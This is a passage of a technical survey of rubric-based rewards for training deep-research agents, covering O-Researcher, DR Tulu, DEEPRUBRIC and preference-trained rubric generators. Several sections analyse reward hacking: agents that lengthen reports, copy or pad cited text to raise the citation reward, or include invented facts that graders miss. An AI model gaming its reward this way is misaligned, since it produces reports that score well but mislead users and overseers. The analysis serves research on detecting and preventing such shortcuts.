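A developer who has no criteria for a particular question can have a model grade every report on the same broad qualities. *O-Researcher* (Yao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used such a grade to train a 72-billion-parameter agent. A language model rated each report on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability, and the average made up 60% of the reward. Correct formatting and tool use made up 20% each. A program scored tool use by the number of searches or the number of pages opened, whichever was smaller. The score rose from 0 at two to 1 at eight, and anything above eight earned −1.

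The agent's responses grew steadily longer during training. The grader may have scored long reports higher, and the agent may have exploited that. Shao and colleagues warn in a blog post about DR Tulu that a grader with only general instructions consistently favors certain styles and lengths, and that a model can learn to produce those instead of learning to combine sources.

But length alone does not prove reward hacking. The agent also searched more and opened many more pages, which the reward encouraged, so it had more to report. Its citation accuracy rose slightly during reinforcement learning, from 29.1% to 32.0%, which would be surprising if the extra text were only padding. Accuracy had been 44.3% in the original model and fell before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate example reports.

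A direct test would be to pad finished reports with text that adds nothing and see whether their grades rise. The benchmark scores can't replace this test. Reinforcement learning raised the agent's score on DeepResearch Bench from 46.2 to 48.5, but that benchmark grades the same four qualities as the reward, so a shortcut that inflates the reward may well inflate the benchmark score too.

### New criteria from the agent's own reports

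DR Tulu's developers wanted criteria that fit each question and adapt as the agent changes. They released the first version in November 2025. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, describes a version trained for longer. The agent starts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. It first imitates about 16,000 example sessions, then trains with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers.

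The method works like this:

1. Before training, a program searches for each question, and a language model writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in the rubric for the whole run.
2. In each training step, the agent writes eight reports for each of 32 questions.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight reports on a question, the search results behind them and the current criteria. It proposes up to five new criteria, positive or negative, that separate the better reports from the worse ones. A positive criterion describes a strength or a new piece of evidence.
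4. The training grader, GPT-4.1-mini, scores every report on the old and new criteria together, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. A program calculates the standard deviation of the eight reports' scores on each evolving criterion. It drops any criterion with a standard deviation of zero and keeps at most five of the rest, those with the highest values.

The new criteria therefore apply immediately to the reports that prompted them. This lets the method add criteria about faults, and the RubricHub rubrics had few such criteria. GPT-4.1 is instructed to propose negative criteria only for clear mistakes, not for missing strengths, and to propose nothing if the rubric already covers the differences.

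About 4,000 of the questions come from *Rubrics as Rewards* and keep their original rubrics, which were written without search. For these questions, only the evolving criteria can draw on retrieved documents.

The model that writes the search-based criteria is also prompted to combine several testable requirements in each one. Mahmoud and colleagues found that one of the most common grader errors was accepting a report that meets only part of such a criterion. DR Tulu's grader can give half marks, which helps, but only if it detects that a requirement is missing.

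### One round with numbers

Suppose the city council's question about electric buses comes up in training, with four reports in the group instead of eight. The original rubric has four criteria worth 8 points in total. An earlier round added a criterion about grants.

Report 2 covers all the original criteria, but only by pasting long passages from a transport agency's study. GPT-4.1 notices the pasting. It also notices that reports 1 and 3 found battery prices from the past year, and it proposes a criterion for each observation. All the weights and scores here are invented:

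| | Weight | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 | Standard deviation of verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four original criteria | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | – |
| Mentions grants for buying the buses (earlier round) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses battery prices from the past year (new) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Pastes long passages from a source (new) | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0.43 |
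| **Score** (points ÷ 11) | | **0.91** | **0.55** | **0.82** | **0.55** | |
| Advantage with the new criteria | | +1.26 | −0.98 | +0.70 | −0.98 | |
| Advantage without them | | +0.45 | +1.34 | −0.45 | −1.34 | |

GRPO would have reinforced the pasted report more than any other, but the new criteria make it discourage that report as much as the weakest one. After the update, the program drops the criterion about grants, because every report now meets it, and keeps the two new criteria for the next time the question comes up.

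If all four reports had pasted from their sources, the filter would have dropped the criterion against pasting, because its scores would have had a standard deviation of zero. GPT-4.1 is also instructed to leave out criteria that apply equally to every response. The method can therefore counter a shortcut only while some reports use it and others don't.

The program also drops a negative criterion after it has worked. Once no report contains pasted text, nothing in the question's rubric penalizes pasting until GPT-4.1 detects a new case.

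A high standard deviation doesn't mean that a criterion is important, either. In a group of eight reports, a dangerous error in one report gives a standard deviation of 0.33, while a minor difference in style that splits the group in half gives 0.50. If there are more than five criteria, the one about style is more likely to be kept.

Each question has its own list of evolving criteria, so GPT-4.1 has to spot the same shortcut separately on each one. The full run covered its questions about 14.5 times in 4,000 steps, so each question came up roughly every 280 steps. A shortcut that spreads within about 20 steps, as "feel free" did in CHERRL, could take over before most questions come up again, unless criteria added for other questions in the meantime suppress it.

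### Rewards for citing, searching and formatting

Because the rubric scores do not depend on the sources, Shao and colleagues add a separate reward for citations. A language model splits the report into claims, and a grader reads each claim next to the snippets cited for it. It gives each claim *c* two marks:

- **Recall, r(c),** is 1 if the snippets fully support the claim, 0.5 if they partly support it and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if it needs none and 0 if it needs one.
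- **Precision, p(c),** is 1 if the snippets are relevant to the claim and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.

A program combines the two marks and averages the result over all the claims in the report:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}, \qquad R_{\text{citation}} = 0.6 \times \text{mean}\,f(c) + 0.4 \times \frac{\text{valid source labels}}{\text{source labels cited}}$$

If both marks are 0, *f(c)* is 0. A source label is valid if it belongs to a snippet that the agent retrieved, so inventing a source lowers the reward, as does citing a real source for something it does not support or leaving out a necessary citation. This reward checks each claim only against the sources cited for it, while the reward of Zhang and colleagues pools all the cited pages.

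The other two rewards are simpler:

$$R_{\text{search}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{number of searches}}{3},\, 1\right), \qquad R_{\text{format}} = 0.5\,a + 0.3\,c + 0.2\,q$$

Here *a* is 1 if the output contains a properly marked answer, *c* is 1 if it contains at least one citation, and *q* is 1 if it contains at least one search query. Each is 0 otherwise. The search reward counts any search that isn't blank, whether or not it finds anything useful. All three rewards have small weights compared with the rubric score.

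### Why copying pays

A sentence copied word for word from a snippet is sure to be relevant to it and fully supported by it, but a sentence that combines two sources in the agent's own words may not be. Suppose a bus report makes ten cited claims in the agent's own words, and the grader finds five fully supported and five partly supported. The average *f(c)* is 0.83 and the citation reward is 0.90, whereas ten copied sentences would get a reward of 1.00.

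A small weight shrinks the difference, but GRPO compares reports only within a group. If the reports in a group have nearly equal rubric scores, a small citation bonus can determine which one training reinforces.

Copying also lets the agent raise its reward by padding the report. The grader checks whether a snippet is relevant to the sentence that cites it, not whether the sentence is relevant to the question. If the agent adds ten copied sentences about the history of trams to its own ten claims, the citation reward rises from 0.90 to 0.95. Shao and colleagues also describe this shortcut, in which the agent writes an overlong paragraph that collects rubric points and follows it with irrelevant statements with citations. They give copying and padding as examples of what negative criteria can catch, but don't report how often either occurred before or after such criteria appeared.

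The agent could have learned to copy before it was trained with rewards. The paper includes one of the example sessions the model learned to imitate, a report on AI in education. One of its cited passages reproduces 40 words of a retrieved snippet, leaving out only an abbreviation in brackets and a date range at the end. A single example can't show how common copying was in the training data, but *OPD Before RL* pointed to a similar route, in which reinforcement learning amplifies a habit the model may have learned by imitation.

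The finished agent does more than copy. Shao and colleagues tested it on 47 questions about disease-causing gene variants, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. One measure was whether a report contained at least one statement about how several sources relate to each other, such as whether they conflict. DR Tulu matched or beat much larger commercial systems on this and on how well its sources supported its claims, though it trailed the best of them on the correctness of its final answers. Because a report needed only one such statement to pass, it could still copy most of its text.

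### General, closed-book and search-based rubrics

To find out which kind of rubric works best, Shao and colleagues trained three copies of an early version of the agent for 500 steps each, without evolving criteria. One copy had a single general rubric covering comprehensiveness, thoroughness, factual accuracy and coherence. The others had closed-book or search-based rubrics for each question. The first release of the paper gives these scores:

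| Rubric in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 69.6 | 39.4 | 55.0 |
| General | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 34.1 | 53.9 |
| Closed-book | 83.2 | 34.8 | 65.0 | 37.6 | 55.2 |
| Search-based | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 | 56.7 |

The conference version revises the averages to 54.7 before training, 54.8 with the general rubric, 55.6 with closed-book rubrics and 56.7 with search-based ones. Its text still states that training with the general rubric made the agent worse, which was true of the original averages but not of the revised ones.

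Almost all the improvement over the starting model comes from ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature. Citations matter most on this benchmark, since citation precision and recall make up half the score. All three copies trained with the citation reward as well as their rubric, and the copy with the general rubric gained 7.2 points even though that rubric has no criterion about citations. The citation reward probably accounts for much of the increase in all three runs.

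The rubrics made more difference on the other benchmarks, where the search-based run mostly avoided losses. It scored 3.1 points higher than the closed-book run on HealthBench, 1.9 higher on ResearchQA and 1.7 higher on DeepResearch Bench, but 0.4 lower on ScholarQA-CS2. Writing the criteria from search results seems to have limited the losses from 500 steps of training rather than produced a broad improvement. All the training questions in this comparison came from a scientific research assistant, which may explain some of the losses on medical and general questions. It doesn't easily explain why all three copies got worse on ResearchQA, which also covers scientific literature.

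Some of the smaller differences may be noise. When Shao and colleagues had GPT-4.1 do the same research tasks twice, scores differed by 17.1 points on HealthBench and 9.8 on ResearchQA. If those figures are averages per question and the changes are independent, they would shift the overall score on each test, which has hundreds of questions, by roughly half a point. The other two benchmarks have only 100 questions each, so their overall scores probably vary more. Results also vary by chance between training runs, and the team appears to have trained each copy only once.

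### What a specific criterion can catch

Search-based criteria may work better because they are more specific. Shao and colleagues call a criterion descriptive if it only names a topic to cover, and assertive if it states what the report should say. For the bus question, "gives the lifetime cost of an electric bus" is descriptive, and "puts the lifetime cost of an electric bus at about $1.4 million" is assertive.

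An agent that makes up a cost of $1.1 million meets the descriptive criterion but fails the assertive one. The rubric writer has already looked up the figure, so a grader that reads only the report can catch some invented facts.

A version of GPT-4o with web search classified the criteria and checked the facts in them:

| Rubric | Assertive criteria | Factual accuracy of assertive criteria |
|---|---|---|
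| General | 0% | – |
| Closed-book | 22% | 0.94 |
| Initial search-based | 56% | 0.97 |
| Evolving | 52% | 1.00 |

The accuracy figures exclude facts that the model could not verify, so a score of 1.00 means only that it found no errors. Accuracy matters more as criteria become more specific, because a wrong figure in the rubric would teach the agent to repeat it. A specific criterion can also be too narrow. If two good studies put the cost of a bus at $1.2 million and $1.4 million, a rubric that names only one figure penalizes a report that relies on the other.

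About half of the search-based and evolving criteria remain descriptive, so an agent can still meet many of them by mentioning the right topic.

### Do evolving criteria add anything?

A second comparison started from a slightly different early version of the agent and ran for 650 steps. One copy trained on the initial search-based rubrics alone, and the other also had evolving criteria:

| Rubric in training | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
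|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 76.1 | 34.3 | 67.8 | 38.5 | 54.2 |
| Search-based | 83.2 | 39.3 | 67.8 | 39.0 | 57.3 |
| Search-based and evolving | 84.9 | 38.9 | 68.7 | 40.2 | 58.2 |

Evolving criteria raised the average score by just under 1 point. The largest gain was 1.7 points, on ScholarQA-CS2, and HealthBench fell slightly. Each setting was run only once, so chance could explain an effect this small. Shao and colleagues expected the gap to widen with longer training, as the agent finds more evidence that the initial rubric does not mention, but they stopped this comparison to save money.

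The full run went much further, raising the agent's average score from 53.9 to 63.7 after 1,900 steps. The agent gained 12.1 points on HealthBench and 14.5 on ScholarQA-CS2, where about three quarters of the gain came from citation precision and recall. In the conference version, the agent trained for 4,000 steps and reached an average of about 65.5.

These are large gains on rubrics that the agent did not train on, so reinforcement learning clearly taught it something useful. They can't be attributed to the evolving criteria in particular, because no agent trained for as long on a fixed rubric. Such a run would be expensive, since the full run with evolving criteria took 70 days and roughly 27,000 GPU-hours. Rate limits on search services kept it from going faster.

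### Training without the citation reward

In the full run, Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after step 650. It had stopped improving, and checking every claim slowed training considerably. To see whether this did any harm, they took the agent at step 650 and trained two copies to step 1,300, one with the citation reward and one without:

| | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
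|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With citation reward | 86.4 | 42.7 | 71.0 | 42.1 | 60.6 |
| Without citation reward | 86.7 | 44.7 | 71.9 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

The copy without the citation reward did slightly better on average and no worse on the benchmark that scores citations. Shao and colleagues conclude that DR Tulu improved mainly because of the rubric, not the citation reward.

That conclusion holds better for steps 650 to 1,300 than for the whole run. Both copies had already trained with the citation reward for 650 steps and had presumably learned most of what they could from it. The comparison between general, closed-book and search-based rubrics fell entirely within those first 650 steps, where the gains on ScholarQA-CS2 look most like an effect of the citation reward. The test also doesn't show that the agent would keep citing well indefinitely. Citation quality later dropped in the full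 run, and the team turned the reward back on for steps 3,350 to 4,000.

This drop shows that evolving criteria can fail to prevent citations from getting weaker. In principle, GPT-4.1 could have noticed the weaker citations and proposed negative criteria against them, but either it didn't do so often enough or the grader couldn't apply such criteria without seeing the sources.

### Python code in a literature survey

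The most direct evidence that evolving criteria suppress bad behaviour comes from a much smaller experiment. Shao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on a single request for a comprehensive survey paper on retrieval-augmented generation (having a language model look up documents before it answers). The model had no search tool. The initial rubric had one criterion, that the answer mention the first paper to propose the technique. One run kept this rubric throughout, and another added evolving criteria.

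Some of the answers consisted largely of Python code. In the paper's example, the model seems to have taken "survey" to mean a questionnaire. It wrote a program that loads a file of survey responses and looks for similar ones. In the run with evolving criteria, the rubric came to include criteria that penalized irrelevant code, and the model produced fewer answers with code than under the fixed rubric.

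This shows that the method can detect and reduce an unexpected fault without anyone specifying it beforehand. It is weaker evidence about reward hacking, because the initial rubric gave no credit for code. Writing code was an unwanted habit that Qwen models were already known for, not a way to get a higher score. A habit that earns no reward should be easier to train away than one that does, such as copying from sources.

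The fixed rubric also gave very little training signal for the evolving criteria to outweigh. Once every answer in a group mentions the right paper, GRPO has almost nothing left to learn from that rubric. Any reasonable criterion added at that point might have reduced the code, even a positive one about explaining recent research. A harder test would start from a full search-based rubric and add a known bonus for some shortcut, as Wang, Hao and colleagues did in CHERRL, to see whether the evolving criteria could outweigh it.

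### When a higher training reward goes with a worse agent

Shao and colleagues also compared two agents, one trained from plain Qwen3-8B and the other from the version that had first imitated example sessions. The agent that skipped imitation earned a higher training reward, but it did much worse on the benchmarks and used many more tool calls.

They suggest several possible reasons. The benchmarks use different criteria from the training rubrics, so an agent can do well on one set and badly on the other. The agent may also have learned to write reports that GPT-4.1-mini scores highly but the benchmarks' grading models do not, which would be reward hacking. A weak starting model may make the problem worse. If all eight reports on a question are poor, the grader may score them on superficial features, and GRPO reinforces the reports that score higher.

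GPT-4.1 writes the evolving criteria from each agent's reports, so the two agents had different rubrics, and equal rewards would not have meant equal quality. Even within one run, the filter removes criteria that every report meets and makes room for ones on which the reports still differ, so an agent can improve without its reward rising. In the full run, the reward fell whenever the team ran out of search credit and jumped after a restart near step 2,000, while the benchmark scores generally kept improving.

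Shao and colleagues find that higher rewards usually go with better benchmark results when two runs start from the same model. Grader error could still explain the mismatch. A reference panel like that of Mahmoud and colleagues could help test this by scoring reports from both mismatched agents against the initial search-based criteria, which do not depend on the agent. If the panel scored the agent that skipped imitation much lower than GPT-4.1-mini did, the grader would be at fault. If the panel's scores matched GPT-4.1-mini's, the problem would more likely be what the criteria leave out.

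## Generating rubrics from evidence and from human preferences

DR Tulu adds criteria during training, so a strong model has to read every new group of reports. Two projects from 2026 instead try to write a better rubric before training starts. Zhu, Wei and colleagues try to prevent rubrics that miss what a question needs, using a method called *DEEPRUBRIC*. Lv and colleagues, at Tencent and Fudan University, try to prevent rubrics that don't match the judgments of people who read the reports.

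### Collecting the evidence before writing the question

A model that writes a rubric for an existing question has to guess what the asker needs. Zhu, Wei and colleagues avoid the guess by writing the question last:

1. A program picks a topic from Wikipedia or from OpenScholar, a collection of scientific papers.
2. DeepSeek-V3.2 turns the topic into a broad question, splits it into sub-questions, and splits those again. A program retrieves documents for each sub-question, and a model extracts short factual statements from them. The prompt asks for at least one sub-question about alternatives, one about risks or failures, and one about numbers.
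3. A branch ends when the model finds nothing more worth asking, when no documents answer the next sub-question, or at the third level below the root. The sub-questions at the ends are the leaves. An average tree has about 39.
4. DeepSeek-V3.2 selects about five leaves that cover different aspects of the topic. It merges them step by step into one research question and writes about seven criteria from them.
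5. GPT-5.1 checks the question and rubric against the selected leaves, then keeps, revises or drops the pair.

Here is a small invented tree:

- What decides whether electric buses suit a city?
  - What do they cost compared with diesel buses?
    - **Leaf A:** How do the purchase prices compare? *An electric bus costs $250,000 more.*
    - **Leaf B:** How do the running costs compare? *An electric bus saves $30,000 a year.*
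  - What goes wrong in service?
    - **Leaf C:** How much range do they lose in winter? *About a third at −10 °C.*
  - How did cities introduce them?
    - **Leaf D:** Who drove the first one? *A retired tram driver.*

The model discards leaf D as trivial and merges the others into a question: "Under what conditions does an electric bus save a cold city money?" The rubric comes from the same leaves:

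| Type | Criterion | Weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | Puts the extra purchase price at about $250,000 | 0.9 | Leaf A |
| Factual | Puts the yearly saving at about $30,000 | 0.9 | Leaf B |
| Factual | States that range falls by about a third at −10 °C | 0.7 | Leaf C |
| Logical | Weighs the higher price against the savings and the effect of winter | 1.0 | – |

In the real data, 58.4% of the criteria are factual and the rest are logical, meaning they check a comparison or a chain of reasoning.

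The question now covers what the rubric grades, because both come from the same tree. But the method does this by choosing the question, so the agent gets less practice with needs that a real user leaves unstated. Zhu, Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their questions reflect the two collections rather than what people ask. Their copy of Wikipedia also dates from December 2018, which makes it a poor source for battery prices.

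Matching rubrics to questions was hard even with a tree. Of the 9,838 pairs that DeepSeek-V3.2 produced, GPT-5.1 left 0.6% unchanged, revised 91.5% and dropped the rest. The main reason for 56.4% of the revisions was that the rubric did not fit the question. GPT-5.1 could use only statements from the selected leaves, so it could not add facts of its own.

It also had instructions to treat negative criteria as a problem unless they were explicitly justified, and removing them was the main reason for 8.2% of the revisions. The finished rubrics therefore mostly reward what a report contains. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, rubrics with this imbalance produced longer answers with more false claims.

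### The reward

The rubric score makes up half of the training reward, and the rest comes from formatting (0.2), citations (0.2) and searching (0.1). The training grader, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, receives the supporting evidence for each factual criterion, so it can reject an invented figure that a criterion covers. Its instructions also forbid giving credit for merely mentioning a related topic, a common grader error that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

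The citation reward is adapted from DR Tulu's and still rewards copying. The grader's instructions describe the wording of a fully supported claim as "almost identical" to the source. In the earlier example of ten cited claims, copied sentences had a citation reward 0.10 higher than sentences in the agent's own words. Here that difference would add 0.02 to the total reward, about as much as raising one of seven equal criteria by one step on the 0–4 scale. The agent can gain up to 0.024 more by citing six different passages and spreading the citations through the report. The search reward reaches its maximum after six tool calls, regardless of what they return.

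None of this shows that the agent learned to copy or to scatter citations. But the rubrics stay fixed, so nothing would penalize either behavior if it appeared.

### Thirteen times fewer GPU-hours

Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept 9,064 pairs. They first trained Qwen3-8B to imitate 200 research sessions by GPT-5.1, then trained it with GRPO on the remaining questions for 140 steps. During training the agent searched only the two local collections. In the tests it searched the live web. They compared it with the first released version of DR Tulu, which starts from the same base model:

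| Agent | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average | Reports sampled | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, imitation only | 79.5 | 64.8 | 38.0 | 60.8 | – | – |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, 75 steps | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 | 38,400 | 402 |
| *DEEPRUBRIC*, 140 steps | 86.0 | 75.2 | 43.6 | 68.3 | 71,680 | 750 |
| DR Tulu, imitation only | 72.3 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 59.9 | – | – |
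| DR Tulu, 1,000 steps | 86.7 | 71.1 | 41.8 | 66.5 | 256,000 | 6,000 |
| DR Tulu, 1,900 steps | 86.8 | 74.3 | 43.4 | 68.2 | 486,400 | 9,700 |

The two finished agents perform about equally well, but *DEEPRUBRIC* used about 13 times fewer GPU-hours for reinforcement learning. Each report took about half as many GPU-hours for reasons unrelated to rubrics: its agent didn't have to wait for web searches, and the two teams used different chips. The rest of the reduction comes from needing 6.8 times fewer reports to reach the same score.

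Better rubrics could explain why fewer reports were enough, but the two agents also differ in their questions, their training grader and the weight of the citation reward. *DEEPRUBRIC* started reinforcement learning 7 points ahead on ScholarQA-CS2. Citation precision and recall then accounted for about 70% of its further gain on that benchmark, much as they had for DR Tulu. Zhu, Wei and colleagues credit the whole procedure, including the varied questions and the local search, rather than any single part.

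### How much does the tree contribute?

To isolate the rubrics, Zhu, Wei and colleagues kept the training questions and changed only how the criteria were written. They trained each version for 75 steps:

| Rubrics | ScholarQA-CS2 | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the tree, revised | 85.1 | 74.2 | 41.9 | 67.1 |
| From the tree, unrevised | 83.8 | 73.2 | 39.9 | 65.6 |
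| Closed-book | 83.2 | 70.4 | 40.7 | 64.8 |
| Search-based | 80.6 | 72.1 | 37.3 | 63.3 |

The full method beat closed-book rubrics by 2.3 points, but GPT-5.1 apparently did not revise the closed-book rubrics. The closest comparison is therefore with the unrevised tree rubrics, which were only 0.8 points ahead. Revision by a stronger model may have helped more than the tree did. The test also somewhat favours the tree, because the questions were written to fit it.

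Search-based rubrics did worse than closed-book ones in one study, but about 1 point better in DR Tulu (Shao and colleagues). Both teams appear to have trained each version only once, so these small differences may be noise. Retrieving documents before writing criteria is a less reliable improvement than DR Tulu's results alone suggest.

A test that involved no training gives clearer support for tree rubrics. Zhu, Wei and colleagues took 750 reports by their trained agent and made a corrupted copy of each, replacing three to five names, dates or other facts with plausible errors. A grader then scored both versions. It ranked the original higher in 93.9% of pairs with tree rubrics and 86.8% with search-based rubrics, counting ties as half. The difference is too large to attribute to chance, so tree rubrics are better at catching false facts, at least when a report contains several planted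 errors. However, an agent in training might settle on errors that no criterion covers.

### Did the agent exploit the rubrics?

Zhu, Wei and colleagues did not measure reward hacking. A direct measurement would track the gap between the training grader's scores and a stronger grader's, as Yang and colleagues did in *Rubric Dropout*.

There is some indirect evidence. The benchmarks use Gemini and GPT models as graders, while the training grader was a Qwen model, so the gains are unlikely to come only from the training grader's quirks. People also compared 30 pairs of reports by *DEEPRUBRIC* and DR Tulu without knowing which was which. On factual support, the majority preferred *DEEPRUBRIC* in 15 pairs and DR Tulu in 7, with 8 ties. If the agents were equally good, a split at least that uneven would still occur about one time in seven. Both agents were also trained on rubrics, so the comparison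 can't detect a fault that this training caused in both.

When the team continued training to 285 steps, the reports grew longer and made more claims, but a smaller share of the claims that needed citations had good ones. The ScholarQA-CS2 score fell from 86.0 to 84.5. Training on twice as many questions removed the decline, and the average score over the three benchmarks reached 69.4 at 280 steps. Zhu, Wei and colleagues conclude that the smaller set had too little variety. But an agent that exploits rubric criteria that reward including content would also be expected to write longer reports with weaker support, and seeing each question twice would give it more chance to exploit them. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

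### Using existing questions

A company that wants to train on its users' questions has to start with those questions and write the rubrics afterwards. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026) have an agent research a given question over several rounds before writing its rubric. The agent looks for facts, required structure and common mistakes, and each search builds on what earlier ones found. By contrast, the search-based rubrics in the *DEEPRUBRIC* comparison came from passages that a program retrieved using the question itself as the search query.

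An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on only 1,000 questions, using synthetic rubrics based on GPT-5's research, scored 73.7 on ResearchQA and 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench. Rubrics taken from existing test sets, many written by experts, gave almost the same scores, 73.2 and 42.6. Mei and colleagues did not include closed-book rubrics in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much the research helped.

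### Learning from experts' choices

Evidence can show a council what a bus costs, but not whether the council would prefer a complete report or a short one. Lv and colleagues collect such preferences by asking experts to choose between reports. Choosing is much faster than writing a rubric, and a rubric generator trained on the choices can write criteria for new questions.

The dataset has 5,651 questions in Chinese and English. A language model wrote the questions from chains of linked facts on the web, and GPT-5 rephrased them as research requests. For example, a trivia question about the eye colour of the cat breed that inspired the Cheshire Cat became a request to identify the breed and summarize its coat and eye colours.

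DeepSeek V3.1 and Tongyi DeepResearch wrote several reports on each question. Human reviewers and a language model removed reports with evident factual errors, inconsistent citations or shallow summaries, and kept the best two. Lv and colleagues wanted pairs that were hard to rank, because the generator learns little about fine distinctions from an obviously bad report.

Sixteen experts with at least a master's degree then compared the reports. At least three read each pair without knowing which system had written which report, and the majority chose the better one. Under the guidelines, they were not to favour length, formatting or the number of citations. If the reports had different strengths, they were to put answering the question first, followed by usefulness, completeness and coherence.

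Two experts agreed on 71.4% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. They agreed more often about law and science than about the arts and daily life.

### Rewarding the rubric generator

The generator, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads a question and writes several candidate rubrics. GRPO reinforces those with the highest total reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{preference}} + R_{\text{quality}} + R_{\text{format}}$$

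- **Preference** is +1 if the rubric gives the experts' chosen report the higher score, and −1 otherwise.
- **Quality** is a mark from 0 to 4 by a language model that reads the question and the rubric but no reports.
- **Format** is −1 if a program can't read the rubric, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose experts prefer bus report A, which is accurate but omits charging, to report B, which includes a made-up cost. The original bus rubric scores A at 0.75 and B at 1.00, so the rubric's preference reward is −1. A rubric that also deducts 3 points for unsupported figures scores B at 0.625, so that rubric's preference reward is +1. If both rubrics get 3 for quality, their totals are 2 and 4, and GRPO makes rubrics with the penalty more likely.

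The generator writes closed-book rubrics, using only the question as input. Training can teach it what experts tend to value, but not current facts such as this year's price of an electric bus.

Lv and colleagues set aside a tenth of the pairs, about 565, and checked how often each method picked the report that the experts had chosen:

| Method | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| One general rubric for every question | 48.8% |
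| GPT-5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 59.9% |
| Rubrics from GPT-5, prompted | 60.8% |
| Rubrics from Qwen3-30B-A3B, prompted | 58.5% |
| The same model, fine-tuned on GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| The same model, trained on the quality reward | 61.5% |
| The same model, trained on the preference reward | 64.8% |
| The same model, trained on the combined reward | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance on these pairs. The trained generator beat GPT-5's rubrics by about 5 points, and most of its improvement came from the experts' choices. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points with this many pairs, so the ranking of the last two methods is uncertain.

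Lv and colleagues are too generous when they treat the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical ceiling and conclude that the generator closes most of the gap. The generator has to predict a majority vote, which is more stable than one expert's choice. If every pair were equally contentious, a perfect predictor would match the majority of three experts about 92% of the time. The ceiling would be as low as 71% only if the experts were certain about some pairs and guessing on the rest.

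### Training report writers with the generator

Next, Lv and colleagues used the rubrics to train Tongyi DeepResearch, with Qwen3-235B-A22B as the training grader. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded the finished agents on DeepResearch Bench:

| Rubrics in training | Correct choices between reports | DeepResearch Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | – | 41.8 |
| General | 48.8% | 42.9 |
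| GPT-5 | 60.8% | 43.4 |
| Fine-tuned generator | about 60% | 43.4 |
| Preference-trained generator | 65.7% | 49.3 |

The last row shows a large improvement. The generator also raised the score from 40.5 to 45.2 in a simpler setup without separate steps for updating notes and drafting the report.

However, better prediction of experts' choices doesn't fully explain the result. Switching from the general rubric to GPT-5's rubrics raised accuracy by 12 points but the benchmark score by only 0.5. Switching from GPT-5's rubrics to the trained generator's raised accuracy by another 5 points and the benchmark score by 5.9. Either something else about the trained generator's rubrics made them better for training, or chance played a large part, which is hard to rule out because each agent appears to have been trained only once.

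As with *O-Researcher*, the benchmark grades mostly the same qualities as the training reward, so it may miss the same shortcuts. Lv and colleagues name reward hacking as a problem with earlier rubrics, but they measured only accuracy and benchmark scores. They did not ask the experts to compare reports from before and after training.

The rubrics leave some room for exploitation. Negative criteria make up 21.9% of the items, far more than in *DEEPRUBRIC*, but only about 12% of the total weight, because the prompt limits penalties to 1 or 2 points. In a sample rubric for a report on common network failures, a report gains 5 points for clear organization and loses 2 for misleading technical errors. The grader receives the report and one criterion but no sources, and the reward has no separate citation score, so a confident report with a few invented details could easily score higher than a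 careful but less tidy one.

### Does the rubric still work after training?

The generator learned from reports by agents that had never trained on its rubrics. Once an agent optimizes for a rubric, it may write reports unlike any in the dataset, and a rubric that picked the better of two ordinary reports may fail on them. *RubricArmor* makes the same point about any rubric that stays fixed during training.

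The filtering makes this more likely. Because the reviewers had already removed reports with evident factual errors, a criterion against such errors would seldom have helped the generator predict the experts' choice. The preference reward therefore did little to reinforce writing such a criterion or weighting it heavily. If training later leads the agent to invent facts, the rubric may have no criterion that penalizes this. *CARE* (2026) calls this incomplete coverage and distinguishes it from a flawed rubric, in which an existing criterion has a loophole.

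Theory supports the worry but also explains why hard pairs are useful. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, derive how good a model's answers will be after training on an imperfect reward. Under simplifying assumptions, the expected true quality is

$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

Here *q(u)* is the true quality of answers that the reward scores at *u*, and β sets how strongly training holds the model near its starting point. With β = 0.1, answers that score 1 count about 148 times as much as answers that score 0.5. The result therefore depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are really good.

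A rubric built by comparing pairs of strong reports can separate good reports from very good ones. The comparisons don't show whether a bad report could also score near the top. To show that, the dataset would need to include bad reports that the rubric scores highly.

A rubric can improve training even if it was refined on answers that the trained model did not write. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on health questions, using rubrics that GPT-4.1 had refined by comparing other models' answers. The judge preferred the trained model to the standard Qwen3-8B in 22.4% of comparisons when the refinement used one pair of good answers, 26.5% when it used one pair of excellent answers, and 34.4% when it used four varied pairs of excellent answers. However, these models answered questions without doing research, and GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

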